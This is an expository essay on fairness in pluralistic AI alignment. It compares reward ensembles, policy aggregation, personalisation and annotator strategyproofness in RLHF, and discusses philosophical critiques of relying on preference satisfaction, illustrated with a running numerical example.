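Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, divide up the reward instead of the responses. They train several reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that sum to one. The set, or ensemble, is pairwise calibrated if for every prompt and pair of responses,

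$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

The left-hand side is the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first response, and the right-hand side is the share of annotators who do. In the running example, giving a weight of 0.7 to a reward model with M's ranking and 0.3 to one with N's ranking reproduces all six votes exactly. The developer then trains a policy on each reward model. To divide behaviour proportionally, the system draws one policy at random for each prompt, using the weights as probabilities. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users a range of answers, or letting them pick the policy that suits them.

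The method requires several people's answers to each question, but not annotator identifiers. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with every vote share known. However, an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly drawn annotators, the expected squared error in the vote shares would be at most 0.01 for a population of any size, or a typical error of 10 percentage points or less.

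Calibration on pairs does not guarantee proportional behaviour. The two populations that Kim and colleagues describe cast the same votes, so an ensemble built from either one is calibrated for both. A system that draws from the first population's ensemble produces $y$ a third of the time, while one that draws from the second's never does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that settling such questions would require richer data than pairwise comparisons, such as people's favourites from larger sets.

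A developer might also want to exclude extreme reward models. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each one disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that removing the worst outliers has a limited effect on calibration. But a strict cutoff can remove an ordinary minority. In the running example, M's reward model disagrees with people 20% of the time, the lowest rate possible, and N's disagrees 47% of the time. If the developer removed every reward model with more than twice the lowest disagreement rate, N would lose all its influence.

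The researchers trained each ensemble by fitting one reward model to the vote shares, fitting the next to the remaining errors, and then readjusting the weights. They tried this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models often matched the votes better than any single model that always picks one response could. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model predicts probabilities and could also match a 70–30 vote. The reward models in each ensemble ranked responses differently from one another, but the researchers did not train policies on them.

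### When everyone would prefer a compromise

Suppose groups M and N are the same size and the developer can choose policy A (10 for M, 1 for N), policy A′ (1 for M, 10 for N), or a compromise policy E that gives everyone 6. Random dictatorship never selects E because E is nobody's favourite. It picks A or A′ with equal probability, which gives each group an expected 5.5, so everyone would rather have E.

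The method of Kim and colleagues does little better. Every pair of policies splits the vote evenly, so the method uses all three equally often and each group expects 5.67. This doesn't violate their Pareto axiom, which covers only cases where everyone ranks one response above another. The votes would be the same if E gave everyone a 2, and then the lottery would be better for everyone. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which situation applies.

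Random dictatorship has the same weakness in the original running example. It gives M 8.65 and N 2.35, but using A 60% of the time and B 40% would give them 8.8 and 2.6.

These calculations assume that utility adds up across responses. If it doesn't, a mixture can be even worse. Suppose half of an assistant's users put the day first in dates and the other half put the month first. An assistant that followed each convention half the time would leave everyone unsure whether 03/04 was in March or April. Following either convention consistently would be better for everybody, and so would writing out the month.

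### Dividing vetoes instead of responses

A group can also have proportional influence over which policy is chosen, and that policy may mix several responses. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) adapt two ideas from social choice theory to give groups this influence, by treating every possible policy as a point in a geometric space and measuring the size of a set of policies by its volume.

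The first idea is the proportional veto core, which lets any percentage of people veto the same percentage of policies. A coalition with 30% of the people blocks a policy if every member prefers the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 70% of all policies. The core contains the policies that no coalition blocks, and it is never empty. To find a policy in the core, an algorithm lets each person in turn strike out their least favourite policies, up to about an equal share of the total. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest total utility.

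In the running example, the policies are all mixtures of A, B, C and D. M contains 70% of the people, so it can block any policy to which its members prefer more than 30% of the alternatives. They prefer a third of the alternatives to B, so M can block B. N can block any policy that gives its members less than about 3.5. Everyone together can block any inefficient policy. The remaining policies are mixtures of A and B that use A between 3% and 37% of the time.

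Under the second idea, quantile fairness, a policy's score for each person is the percentage of all policies that the person likes no more than that one. The developer chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. In the running example, this is a mixture of 12% A and 88% B, which puts both groups at about the 77th percentile and gives them utilities of 7.4 and 4.5. A smaller N would have less power to veto, but group size does not affect quantile fairness, so the mixture would be the same even if N had only one member. Quantile fairness is therefore closer to maximin than to proportionality, with percentiles in place of utilities.

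Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always puts everyone at or above roughly the 37th percentile. The policy at the centre of the space does so, because any flat cut through the centre leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. In the worst case, people can't do much better. Suppose four users each object to a different one of four responses and care about nothing else. At least one of them gets the response they object to a quarter of the time or more, which leaves that user no higher than the 42nd percentile. (The published example gives each user a different favourite instead, which would allow a higher percentile, but reversing the preferences repairs it.)

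Both rules handle the case with A, A′ and E well. Quantile fairness selects E, which puts each group at the 56th percentile. E is also in the veto core, while an even mixture of A and A′ is not.

Another advantage is that doubling or shifting someone's utilities, which comparisons can't detect, doesn't change either rule's result. The rules still need each person's own strength of preference for one response relative to another.

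The measure of volume is harder to justify. If the developer adds an exact copy of D, M prefers only 17% of the alternatives to B and can no longer block it, although nobody's preferences have changed. Almost all possible policies for a language model produce gibberish, so any fluent assistant would be close to the 100th percentile for everybody, and the ranking would depend on tiny differences. The developer would have to limit the comparison to a sensible set of policies, and that choice could affect who gains.

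Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. In the simplest case, five people each cared about a different warehouse. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 0.02 under quantile fairness, compared with 0.44 when the inspector maximised total utility and 0.29 when it helped the worst-off first. But the researchers gave people utilities on different scales, then converted them to the same scale to judge the results. The experiment shows how mismatched scales harm the other two rules, but is weaker evidence about which rule is best once the scales match.

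### A separate policy for each user

Personalisation divides behaviour as finely as possible by giving each user their own policy. In the running example, members of M would always get A and members of N would always get C. Their utilities would be 10 and 5.5, the highest each group can reach. This outcome would be the best under average utility, leximin and Nash welfare. M would still be better off than N, but the developer could close the gap only by making M worse off.

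The assistant has to learn what each user wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to summarise a few of a person's comparisons as a list of numbers $z$. A reward model $r(x,y,z)$ uses this summary to predict that person's choices. They train both networks together on many people's data, with a penalty that keeps the summaries from straying far from a standard distribution. The developer then trains one policy that takes $z$ as an input, so it can adapt to a new user without further training.

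The unknown scale of people's utilities is also a problem here, because if the reward model gives one user much larger scores than another, that user can dominate the training of the shared policy. Poddar and colleagues address this by replacing raw scores with bounded ones, based on how likely a response is to win comparisons. They report 10 to 25% better predictions than earlier methods on language tasks with conflicting preferences. In simulated control tasks, they reduced the number of questions each user had to answer by choosing informative ones. The method learns from the people in its training data, so someone with very unusual tastes may still get a poorly fitted policy.

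Personalisation removes the conflict only if each response affects just the person who receives it. Two doctors can have assistants that rank patients differently, but a donated kidney still goes to one patient. A charity likewise has to settle on one way to distribute its food, and a forum on which posts to remove. Some people also care about what an assistant tells others, as in Sen's paradox. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because they worry that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and polarise society, which would mean that even private conversations affect other people.

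A developer can personalise the private part of an assistant's behaviour, such as its tone or level of detail, and apply a common rule to the rest. Proportionality is then most useful for shared decisions that recur. If a food charity makes a hundred deliveries a year, a group with 30% of the members could decide where 30 of them go. If there is only one kidney to allocate, the same group would get a 30% chance of deciding who receives it, and whoever lost the draw would get nothing.

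## When stated preferences are a poor guide to what people are owed

Maximin, Nash welfare, floors and lotteries all distribute preference satisfaction, though in different ways. Some philosophers think preference satisfaction is the wrong thing to distribute, because people's preferences can reflect past deprivation, require a lot from others to satisfy, or concern what somebody else gets.

### People who have learned to ask for little

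In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the story to describe adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. The argument against relying on such preferences has four steps:

1. People who have had little for a long time often come to want less, or to be content with less.
2. Their choices and ratings record these reduced wants.
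3. A rule that relies on choices and ratings therefore treats them as better served than they are.
4. Nobody is owed less for having learned to expect less.

Sen (1985), in *Commodities and Capabilities*, supports the first two steps with a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with about 2.5% of the widows, though Sen thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived. Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. The women did the heaviest work for less pay than the men and were never promoted, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were.

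Suppose members of N have used bad software for years and rate every policy at 5 plus half its true value to them. Policy A, which is worth 1 to them, then appears to be worth 5.5, and B, which is worth 5, appears to be worth 7.5. Maximin switches from C to B, and Nash welfare switches from B to A. A floor of 4 no longer protects N, because A appears to meet it.

Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem. They don't record the 5 points that N's members add to everything, and N would still rank C first and A last. But if the differences between policies also feel half as large to them, their choices will be less consistent, and a Bradley–Terry model will infer weaker preferences. If they have adapted as completely as the fox, even their ranking will be wrong.

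A defender of preferences can reply that the remedy is better-informed preferences. Harsanyi wanted to use the preferences people would have with perfect information, and a developer could move closer to that by letting people try each policy for a week before comparing them. The defender can add that adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances is often sensible. Someone who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching has no complaint if others help them teach. Elster himself distinguishes deliberately changing what one wants from unconsciously resigning oneself, but an annotator's choices look the same in either case.

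Nussbaum instead proposes a list of things everyone should be able to do up to some threshold, such as live in good health and take part in politics. This protects Jayamma whatever she says she wants, but someone else has to write the list. A developer could take a more modest step by also measuring what people manage to do with the assistant's answers, such as completing a benefits form correctly. N's low expectations would not affect that measurement.

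### Tastes that cost more to satisfy

Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality? Part 1: Equality of Welfare*, imagines a man, Louis, who is as satisfied as everyone else and then sets out to acquire refined tastes. Once he needs plovers' eggs and old claret to be content, his income no longer satisfies him as well as it did. A society that equalises satisfaction has to give him more money, taken from people with plainer tastes. Dworkin thinks Louis has no claim to that money and concludes that equal satisfaction is the wrong goal.

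The same thing can happen when users share an assistant's computing time. Suppose two users have 12 units between them and each gets one point of utility per unit. Maximin gives them 6 units each. If the second user then develops a taste for elaborate answers and needs two units per point, maximin gives that user 8 units and the first user 4, so both get 4 points. The first user loses a third of their computing time because the second user's taste changed.

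Adding up utilities has the opposite bias and would give all 12 units to the user who is easier to please. Nash welfare keeps the split at 6 units each, because halving one person's utility per unit halves the product for every possible split. This is close to Dworkin's own proposal in the second part of his article, where he argues for equality of resources and imagines people bidding for goods in an auction with equal amounts of money. The mathematicians Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that a market with equal budgets maximises Nash welfare when goods are divisible and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the amounts they receive.

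The strongest reply concerns people who did not choose to need more. A blind user may need a long description to learn what a sighted user sees at a glance in a chart, and giving both the same computing time seems unfair. Dworkin treats disabilities separately from tastes that people endorse as their own. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), G. A. Cohen instead asks whether people could have avoided needing more. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), Richard Arneson keeps preference satisfaction as the measure but equalises people's opportunities for it, so Louis bears the consequences of his own later choices.

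Arneson's answer makes the preference view defensible in principle. But to apply it, a developer would need to know how each person came to have their preferences. Comparisons of responses can show at most how much a response satisfies someone, so a developer cannot use them to distinguish Louis from the blind user.

### Preferences about what others get

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argues that nosy preferences, which he calls external, can make some people count twice. His example is a town that can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. If 40 residents would use the theatre, 30 would use the pool, and 30 would use neither but admire athletes and so favour the pool, the pool wins a vote by 60 to 40. Each swimmer has in effect counted twice, once through their own vote and once through an admirer's. Dworkin argues that if people should count equally, the admirers' votes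 should not decide who gets the facilities.

External preferences can also be hostile. In the running example, suppose each member of M loses 0.3 points for every point that a member of N gets. C now gives M only 3.85, while B gives M 5.5 and N 5. Maximin, which is designed to protect the worst-off, counts M's spite as a hardship, so it switches from C to B and takes half a point from everyone in N. A rule that gives the two groups equal weight switches from B to A, because A now averages 5.35 and B 5.25, and this leaves N with 1.

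In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), Harsanyi counted whatever people would prefer with perfect information, but excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from social utility. He argued that utilitarianism is based on concern for others, so it cannot require anyone to help one person harm another.

Excluding only hostile preferences does not stop the double counting, because the athletes' admirers wish the swimmers well. Excluding every external preference would also remove a parent's hopes for a child and a member of M's wish that N get fair treatment. It can also lead the developer to reject a policy that everyone prefers, which is the conflict with the Pareto criterion that Sen's paradox exposed. A defender of preferences might accept rejecting such a policy when the unanimity depends on malice, but not when it depends on kindness.

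A developer can reduce the influence of external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, by asking people only about responses to their own prompts. That won't work for kidney allocation, where every respondent's answer concerns someone else. Excluding external preferences there would leave no data, so the developer has to treat respondents as judges of a fair allocation instead of as people who stand to gain.

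### Conflict within one person

Some people hold conflicting values. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that pairwise comparisons can hide both the conflict and some of the values. In their model, each person has several weighted priorities, such as saving the most people or protecting their family, and the evidence for each option stays separate until the person answers.

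Let $s^+$ be the weighted evidence for the first option and $s^-$ the weighted evidence for the second. If both are small, the person is indifferent, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and nearly equal, the person is torn, as when choosing whether it hits their mother or a thousand strangers. A Bradley–Terry model uses only $s^+ - s^-$, which is close to zero in both cases.

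The more serious problem for distributive rules concerns priorities about the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a system must assign two equally useful goods, one at a time, to Ann or Bob. A respondent gives a weight of 0.9 to ensuring that each person gets something and 0.1 to helping Ann, a relative of the respondent.

When the developer asks who should get the first good, the egalitarian priority favours Ann if Bob gets the second good and Bob if Ann does. The question is only about the first good, so these considerations cancel, and the respondent picks Ann for the sake of family. The respondent picks Ann for the second good for the same reason. The fitted rule therefore gives Ann both goods, which scores 0.1 on the respondent's own priorities, while splitting them scores 0.95.

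Flanigan and Si prove that when the two sides cancel exactly, no amount of such data can reveal the priority's weight. When they cancel only partly, the data can be misleading. For example, someone who wants Ann to get 55% of the goods and Bob 45% will slightly favor Ann on every question, and a standard method will then assign everything to Ann. The remedy is to ask about whole patterns, as the Gini training method of Siddique, Sinha and Cao does.

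To check whether people feel torn, Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews about kidney allocation, partly with a language model. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging and self-correction, in 18 of the participants. These signs are common in any spoken reasoning, so the figure probably overstates serious conflict. Eight participants showed them on at least two of their three questions.

Their simulations suggest that forced answers usually do little damage to decisions. When simulated people who were torn or indifferent favoured the candidate most like themselves, the learned rule lost 2.6% of the available utility on average and 39% on its worst decision. Letting simulated people report indecision made learning much faster. In one setting, about 25 questions gave a more accurate estimate of their weights than 100 forced comparisons. This result assumes that people report indecision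 honestly and don't use it to avoid thinking.

A preference theorist could answer that people who feel torn still have to choose, and that their choices reveal how they weigh their values. The small average losses support this reply. But it does not apply to the egalitarian respondent, who was never torn and whose main concern does not appear in the data.

### Reasons to overstate a loss

People can pretend to have expensive tastes. Rules that protect the worst-off give them a reason to do so, because these rules give more weight to anyone who appears to lose a great deal.

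Suppose the developer asks all 100 users for their utilities and applies maximin to individuals. If everyone is honest, C wins. But if one member of M falsely reports a utility of 0.5 for each of B, C and D, the lowest reported utility is 0.5 under those three policies and 1 under A, so A wins. That one false report gives M its favourite policy and cuts the utility of each member of N from 5.5 to 1.

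Other rules limit the damage. This lie would fail if maximin were applied to the two groups' averages, because one report among 70 barely moves the average, though a coordinated group could still succeed. One member of N could make B win under the sum only by reporting a utility of −90 for A. If the developer limits reports to a scale from 0 to 10, no single user can change the sum's choice, but the liar can still succeed under maximin applied to individual users.

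People who only compare responses cannot state a number, but they can answer as if they had different or stronger preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how annotators can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF this way, using an example with two annotators. The first values only the first feature of a response, with a weight of 1, and the second gives both features a weight of ½.

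| | Features | True utility for annotator 1 | True utility for annotator 2 | Annotator 1's reported utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response $a$ | ½, ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Response $b$ | ¾, 0 | ¾ | ⅜ | ¾ |

If the annotators answer honestly, maximin selects $a$. If the first annotator instead answers as though the second feature were harmful, with a weight of −1, $a$ appears to be worth nothing to them. Maximin then selects $b$, so the first annotator gains ¼ and the honest annotator loses ⅛.

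Maximising average welfare is also open to manipulation. In another of their examples, one annotator pretends to care enormously about a feature that nobody values. If ten honest annotators each gain 1 point from a useful response, a liar who claims slightly more than 10 points from a useless one can outweigh them all. Actual average welfare then falls almost to zero, while the liar gains very little. This works only if the method accepts a claim more than ten times as strong as any honest annotator's preference, so limiting each person's total weight would help.

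### The price of removing the incentive

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because the person drawn gets their reported favourite and so has no reason to name anything else. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the average welfare under every strategyproof method can be as low as $1/k$ of the best possible, where $k$ is the number of annotators.

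The proof draws on a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published in the 1970s. When there are at least three options, a deterministic rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options. Suppose a rule always follows the first of 100 annotators. That annotator values one response at 1 and a second at 0.99, while everyone else values the first at 0 and the second at 1. The rule picks the first response, which has an average utility of 0.01, over the second, which has an average of almost 1. Choosing the annotator at random does not solve this, because each annotator may have a different favourite while all share a second choice that they value almost as much.

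Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore relax the requirement and allow a small gain from lying. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes its name from maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make a person's answers most probable. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Work out the range of weights that are consistent with each annotator's answers.
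3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, which gives a range of possible medians.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

Suppose five annotators give detail weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, so the assistant gives detailed answers. If the first annotator exaggerates and reports −1,000, the median is still 1, whereas the average would fall from 0.6 to −199. That annotator can move the median only by claiming to like detail more, which would not help them.

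This works if the developer can adjust each feature independently, as in the earlier example where the possible amounts of detail and politeness formed a square. If more detail always made answers less polite, annotators might gain by lying about one feature to influence the other. Estimation errors also leave some room for manipulation. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the gain from lying is at most proportional to

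$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small only if annotator $i$'s comparisons cover the features of every policy that training might produce. Data about the best policy alone are not enough, because a liar could steer training somewhere else.

The welfare guarantee has two parts. The loss in average welfare is at most proportional to

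$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the annotators' comparisons cover the best policy. The first term covers the difference between the median and the average, and it shrinks as annotators join. The second grows with the number of annotators unless each also answers more questions. Ten times as many annotators would each have to make at least a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it from growing.

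The first term also relies on the median approaching the average in a large population. This is true if people's weights are symmetric, but the published proof is meant to apply more generally. If 70% of people give detail a weight of 1 and 30% give it a weight of −3, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, however many annotators there are. The method then produces detailed answers, even though brief ones would give higher average welfare.

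The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how much people mind, so an honest minority with a great deal to lose gets no more protection than one with a slight preference. A developer choosing a distributive rule therefore has to weigh the risk of lies against the harm of ignoring real losses. Paid contractors who never use the product have little reason to lie, while organised groups in a public consultation have more. Some researchers have proposed paying people in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

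### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

A developer could stop treating preference satisfaction as the thing to distribute. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) proposes looking for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

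Gabriel and Keeling start by rejecting two common targets, a system that follows human intentions and one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to a system that many parties use in many domains. They also think both are justified in the wrong way, since neither takes seriously the need to justify what a system does. In their view, a system should follow principles that come from fair processes, and those principles can vary with the context.

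A claim differs from a preference in that other people have a reason to honour it. A user may badly want an assistant to write a false story about a neighbour but have no claim to it. The neighbour has a claim against the story, even if no developer has asked for the neighbour's opinion. On this view, Jayamma's claim to fair pay does not shrink when she stops asking for it, Louis gains no claim by learning to like claret, and M's spite gives M no claim.

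One way to build this into training would be to let preferences guide the model only within limits set by claims:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[v_j(x,y)\big] \ge b_j \text{ for every party } j.$$

Here $r$ is an ordinary reward model for users' preferences. The score $v_j$ measures how fully a response gives party $j$ what the principles require, and $b_j$ is the minimum score. The mathematics is the same as for a welfare floor, but $v_j$ would be trained on different data. Annotators would judge responses against the principles instead of reporting which they like, and the parties would include people who never use the system.

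Suppose the principles entitle every user to answers they can act on, and B, C and D give N such answers but A does not. The developer would then choose B, which has the highest average of the three. Even if years of bad software led N's members to rate A at 5.5, A would still not give them answers they can act on.

This leaves much open, including how to weigh claims of different strengths. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, applies the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients need one kidney and the first has a claim three times as strong, a lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%, but the developer still needs a way to measure the strengths. Gabriel, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, also argues that where norms of justice apply to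 AI systems, developers must pay particular attention to the worst-off. Replacing preferences with claims therefore changes how a developer identifies the worst-off but doesn't settle how much priority they get.

Principles also need interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that in a substantial share of preference data, principles conflict or favour neither response, so annotators have to use their own judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, and warns that they have too much discretion and that nobody scrutinises how they use it. One annotator might prioritise reducing a patient's anxiety, while another prioritises full disclosure. Their personal priorities could then decide the outcome, bringing back the reliance on annotators' preferences that the principles were meant to end.

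In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, RLHF, crowdsourcing and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, all fail to give controversial outputs sufficient justification or political legitimacy. Gabriel and Keeling's approach therefore depends on whether the process that produces the principles is fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends social deliberation but expresses only a hope that fairer and more participatory processes will develop.

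### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers ask what standards an AI system should meet in its role. They argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy. Adding up many people's preferences does not necessarily show what is good for them or what is morally acceptable. But people who disagree about what matters in life can still agree on how a tutor or a triage system should behave.

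A student who asks a tutoring system for a finished essay would probably prefer to get one. If students, parents and teachers have agreed that a tutor should help students learn to write, the system should help with an outline instead. The student's preference still matters for choices that agreement leaves open, such as the tone of the comments.

The main change in training would be to ask annotators whether a response meets a particular standard for a role, such as tutor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against treating such judgements as people's overall preferences. Each role would have its own reward model, so a developer would train several systems to different standards instead of fitting one score to everyone's preferences about everything. Developers already do part of this by giving annotators written guidelines. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that companies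 write the policies that most alignment techniques train systems to follow, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate them.

The result of a negotiation depends on what each side gets if it fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should maximise the product of their gains over that fallback. If M and N would both get 4 without an agreement, his solution is B, which gives them 7 and 5. If M's fallback were instead a product worth 6 to its members, and N's were worth only 1, the solution would be to use A a third of the time and B otherwise. M would then get 8 on average and N about 3.7. N's poor alternatives weaken its bargaining position, much as low expectations weakened its ratings. Negotiators would need a rule against exploiting that weakness, and the proposal to negotiate does not supply one.

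Even when people agree on a norm, the trained system may also fail to follow it. Razeghi points out that many of the judgements made in applying principles appear only in a model's responses in use, so an audit of other text can miss failures. An AI tutor might meet its standards on a fixed set of test essays and still give less help to students who write in a second language. The developer would have to check the tutor's actual responses to those students.

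Narrow roles are easiest to define. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which covers everything from recipes to medical questions. This ideal could rule out A for neglecting N and D for serving everyone worse than necessary. If it permits both B and C, the developer still needs a distributive rule to choose between them.

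## Who decides which distributive rule a model is trained on

Someone has to choose the groups, weights, floors and zero points that a distributive rule needs. Wojtowicz and colleagues assign these choices to a "social planner", economists' term for an imaginary person who decides on society's behalf. In practice, the planner may be whoever writes the training code.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), the researchers chose how to combine stakeholders' preferences. They estimated how much each stakeholder cares about various features, scaled each person's vector of weights to a length of one, and averaged the vectors. They note that they could have used other aggregation rules, or scaled the weights to sum to one instead.

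Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency and another cares equally about urgency and expected benefit. If each stakeholder's weights are scaled to have length one, the average gives urgency 2.4 times as much weight as benefit. If they are scaled to sum to one, urgency gets three times as much. A patient who is one unit more urgent would rank below a patient with 2.7 units more expected benefit under the first convention, and above that patient under the second.

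### Learning the rule from someone's judgements

A developer could try to infer the rule from the judgements of someone whose sense of fairness people trust. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of health officials who decided when to close schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. The method assumes that the official ranks options by a weighted power mean, the family that includes the average ($p=1$), Nash welfare ($p=0$) and maximin ($p=-\infty$). It searches for the value of $p$ that best reproduces the official's choices.

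In the running example, an official who prefers B to both A and C must have a $p$ between about −12 and 0.52. If, in a third question, the official also prefers B to a policy that gives M 6.5 and N 5.4, $p$ must be above about −3.

The official might instead prefer B because they are especially concerned about group N. To separate the two explanations, the developer can ask about cases where N is better off. Suppose one policy gives M a utility of 1 and N a utility of 10, and another gives M 4 and N 6. An official who adds up utilities with equal weight on each group prefers the first, while one who uses Nash welfare with population weights prefers the second. Pardeshi and colleagues can also estimate the weights along with $p$, but this takes more data.

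Their guarantee concerns how often the learned rule mispredicts the official's choice in new comparisons. With $d$ people, known weights and $n$ comparisons, its error rate exceeds that of the best power mean by at most

$$16\sqrt{\frac{2(\log_2 d+1)\log(n+1)+\log(8/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of people matters only through its logarithm, because the preferred option in each pair can switch only a limited number of times as $p$ changes. If the weights are unknown, $8(d\log_2 d+1)$ replaces $2(\log_2 d+1)$, so the amount of data needed grows slightly faster than the population.

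These bounds are very conservative. For 100 people, getting within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about six million comparisons if the weights are known and three billion if they are unknown. If 20% of the official's answers are wrong at random, the official has to give about 2.8 times as many.

In simulations, far fewer comparisons were enough to get useful results. The researchers took utilities that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people connected with a food charity, set $p$ to −1.62, chose random weights, and generated noisy comparisons from them. With more data and less noise, the method recovered the weights more accurately and predicted more comparisons correctly. The estimates of $p$ varied more, possibly because changes in $p$ affect the fit less when $p$ is negative. The simulations show that the method can recover a power mean from someone who uses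 one, but not that any real official uses one.

The method also assumes that utilities can be compared between people. If N's utilities were twice as large as assumed, an official could prefer B because it has the higher total utility, and the judgement would not show that the official gives priority to the worse off.

### Combining judgements about rules

Judges may disagree about the rule. Suppose 40% of them rank policies by average utility, 35% by Nash welfare and 25% by maximin. Adopting the most popular rule, average utility, selects A. Letting the judges vote on pairs of policies selects B, since 60% prefer it to A and 75% prefer it to C. Averaging the judges' values of $p$ is impossible because $p$ is minus infinity for maximin.

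The developer therefore needs a rule for combining judgements about rules, and people can disagree about that rule too. If the judges are the 100 users and they vote in their own interest, M has the majority and selects A. Giving the two groups an equal say would help N, but it requires someone to decide how much each group should count, which is what the vote was meant to settle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of modest conditions in every case. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proves similar results for decisions based on a sample of people and issues. Choosing a distributive rule by surveying a sample of the public is a decision of this kind.

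Some stopping points in this regress are less arbitrary than others. People who disagree about A and B may still agree on a fair way to choose between them, especially if they settle on it before they know who will gain. Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society, relies on this idea.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

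The main experiments on how people would choose such rules for AI date from 2022 and 2023. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 online participants, most of them in the UK. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. Some players had fields with many trees and others had few. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping in the richer fields. Some knew which field was theirs when they chose, while others learned this only afterwards.

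Not knowing their field raised participants' odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the two largest, with about 890 participants each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no reliable difference.

The researchers also gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest usually switched when they would gain by it, whether or not they had known their field.

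Harsanyi attacked maximin as a rule for the extremely cautious, so it matters whether people chose to help the disadvantaged out of caution or fairness. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally describe the choice as fair.

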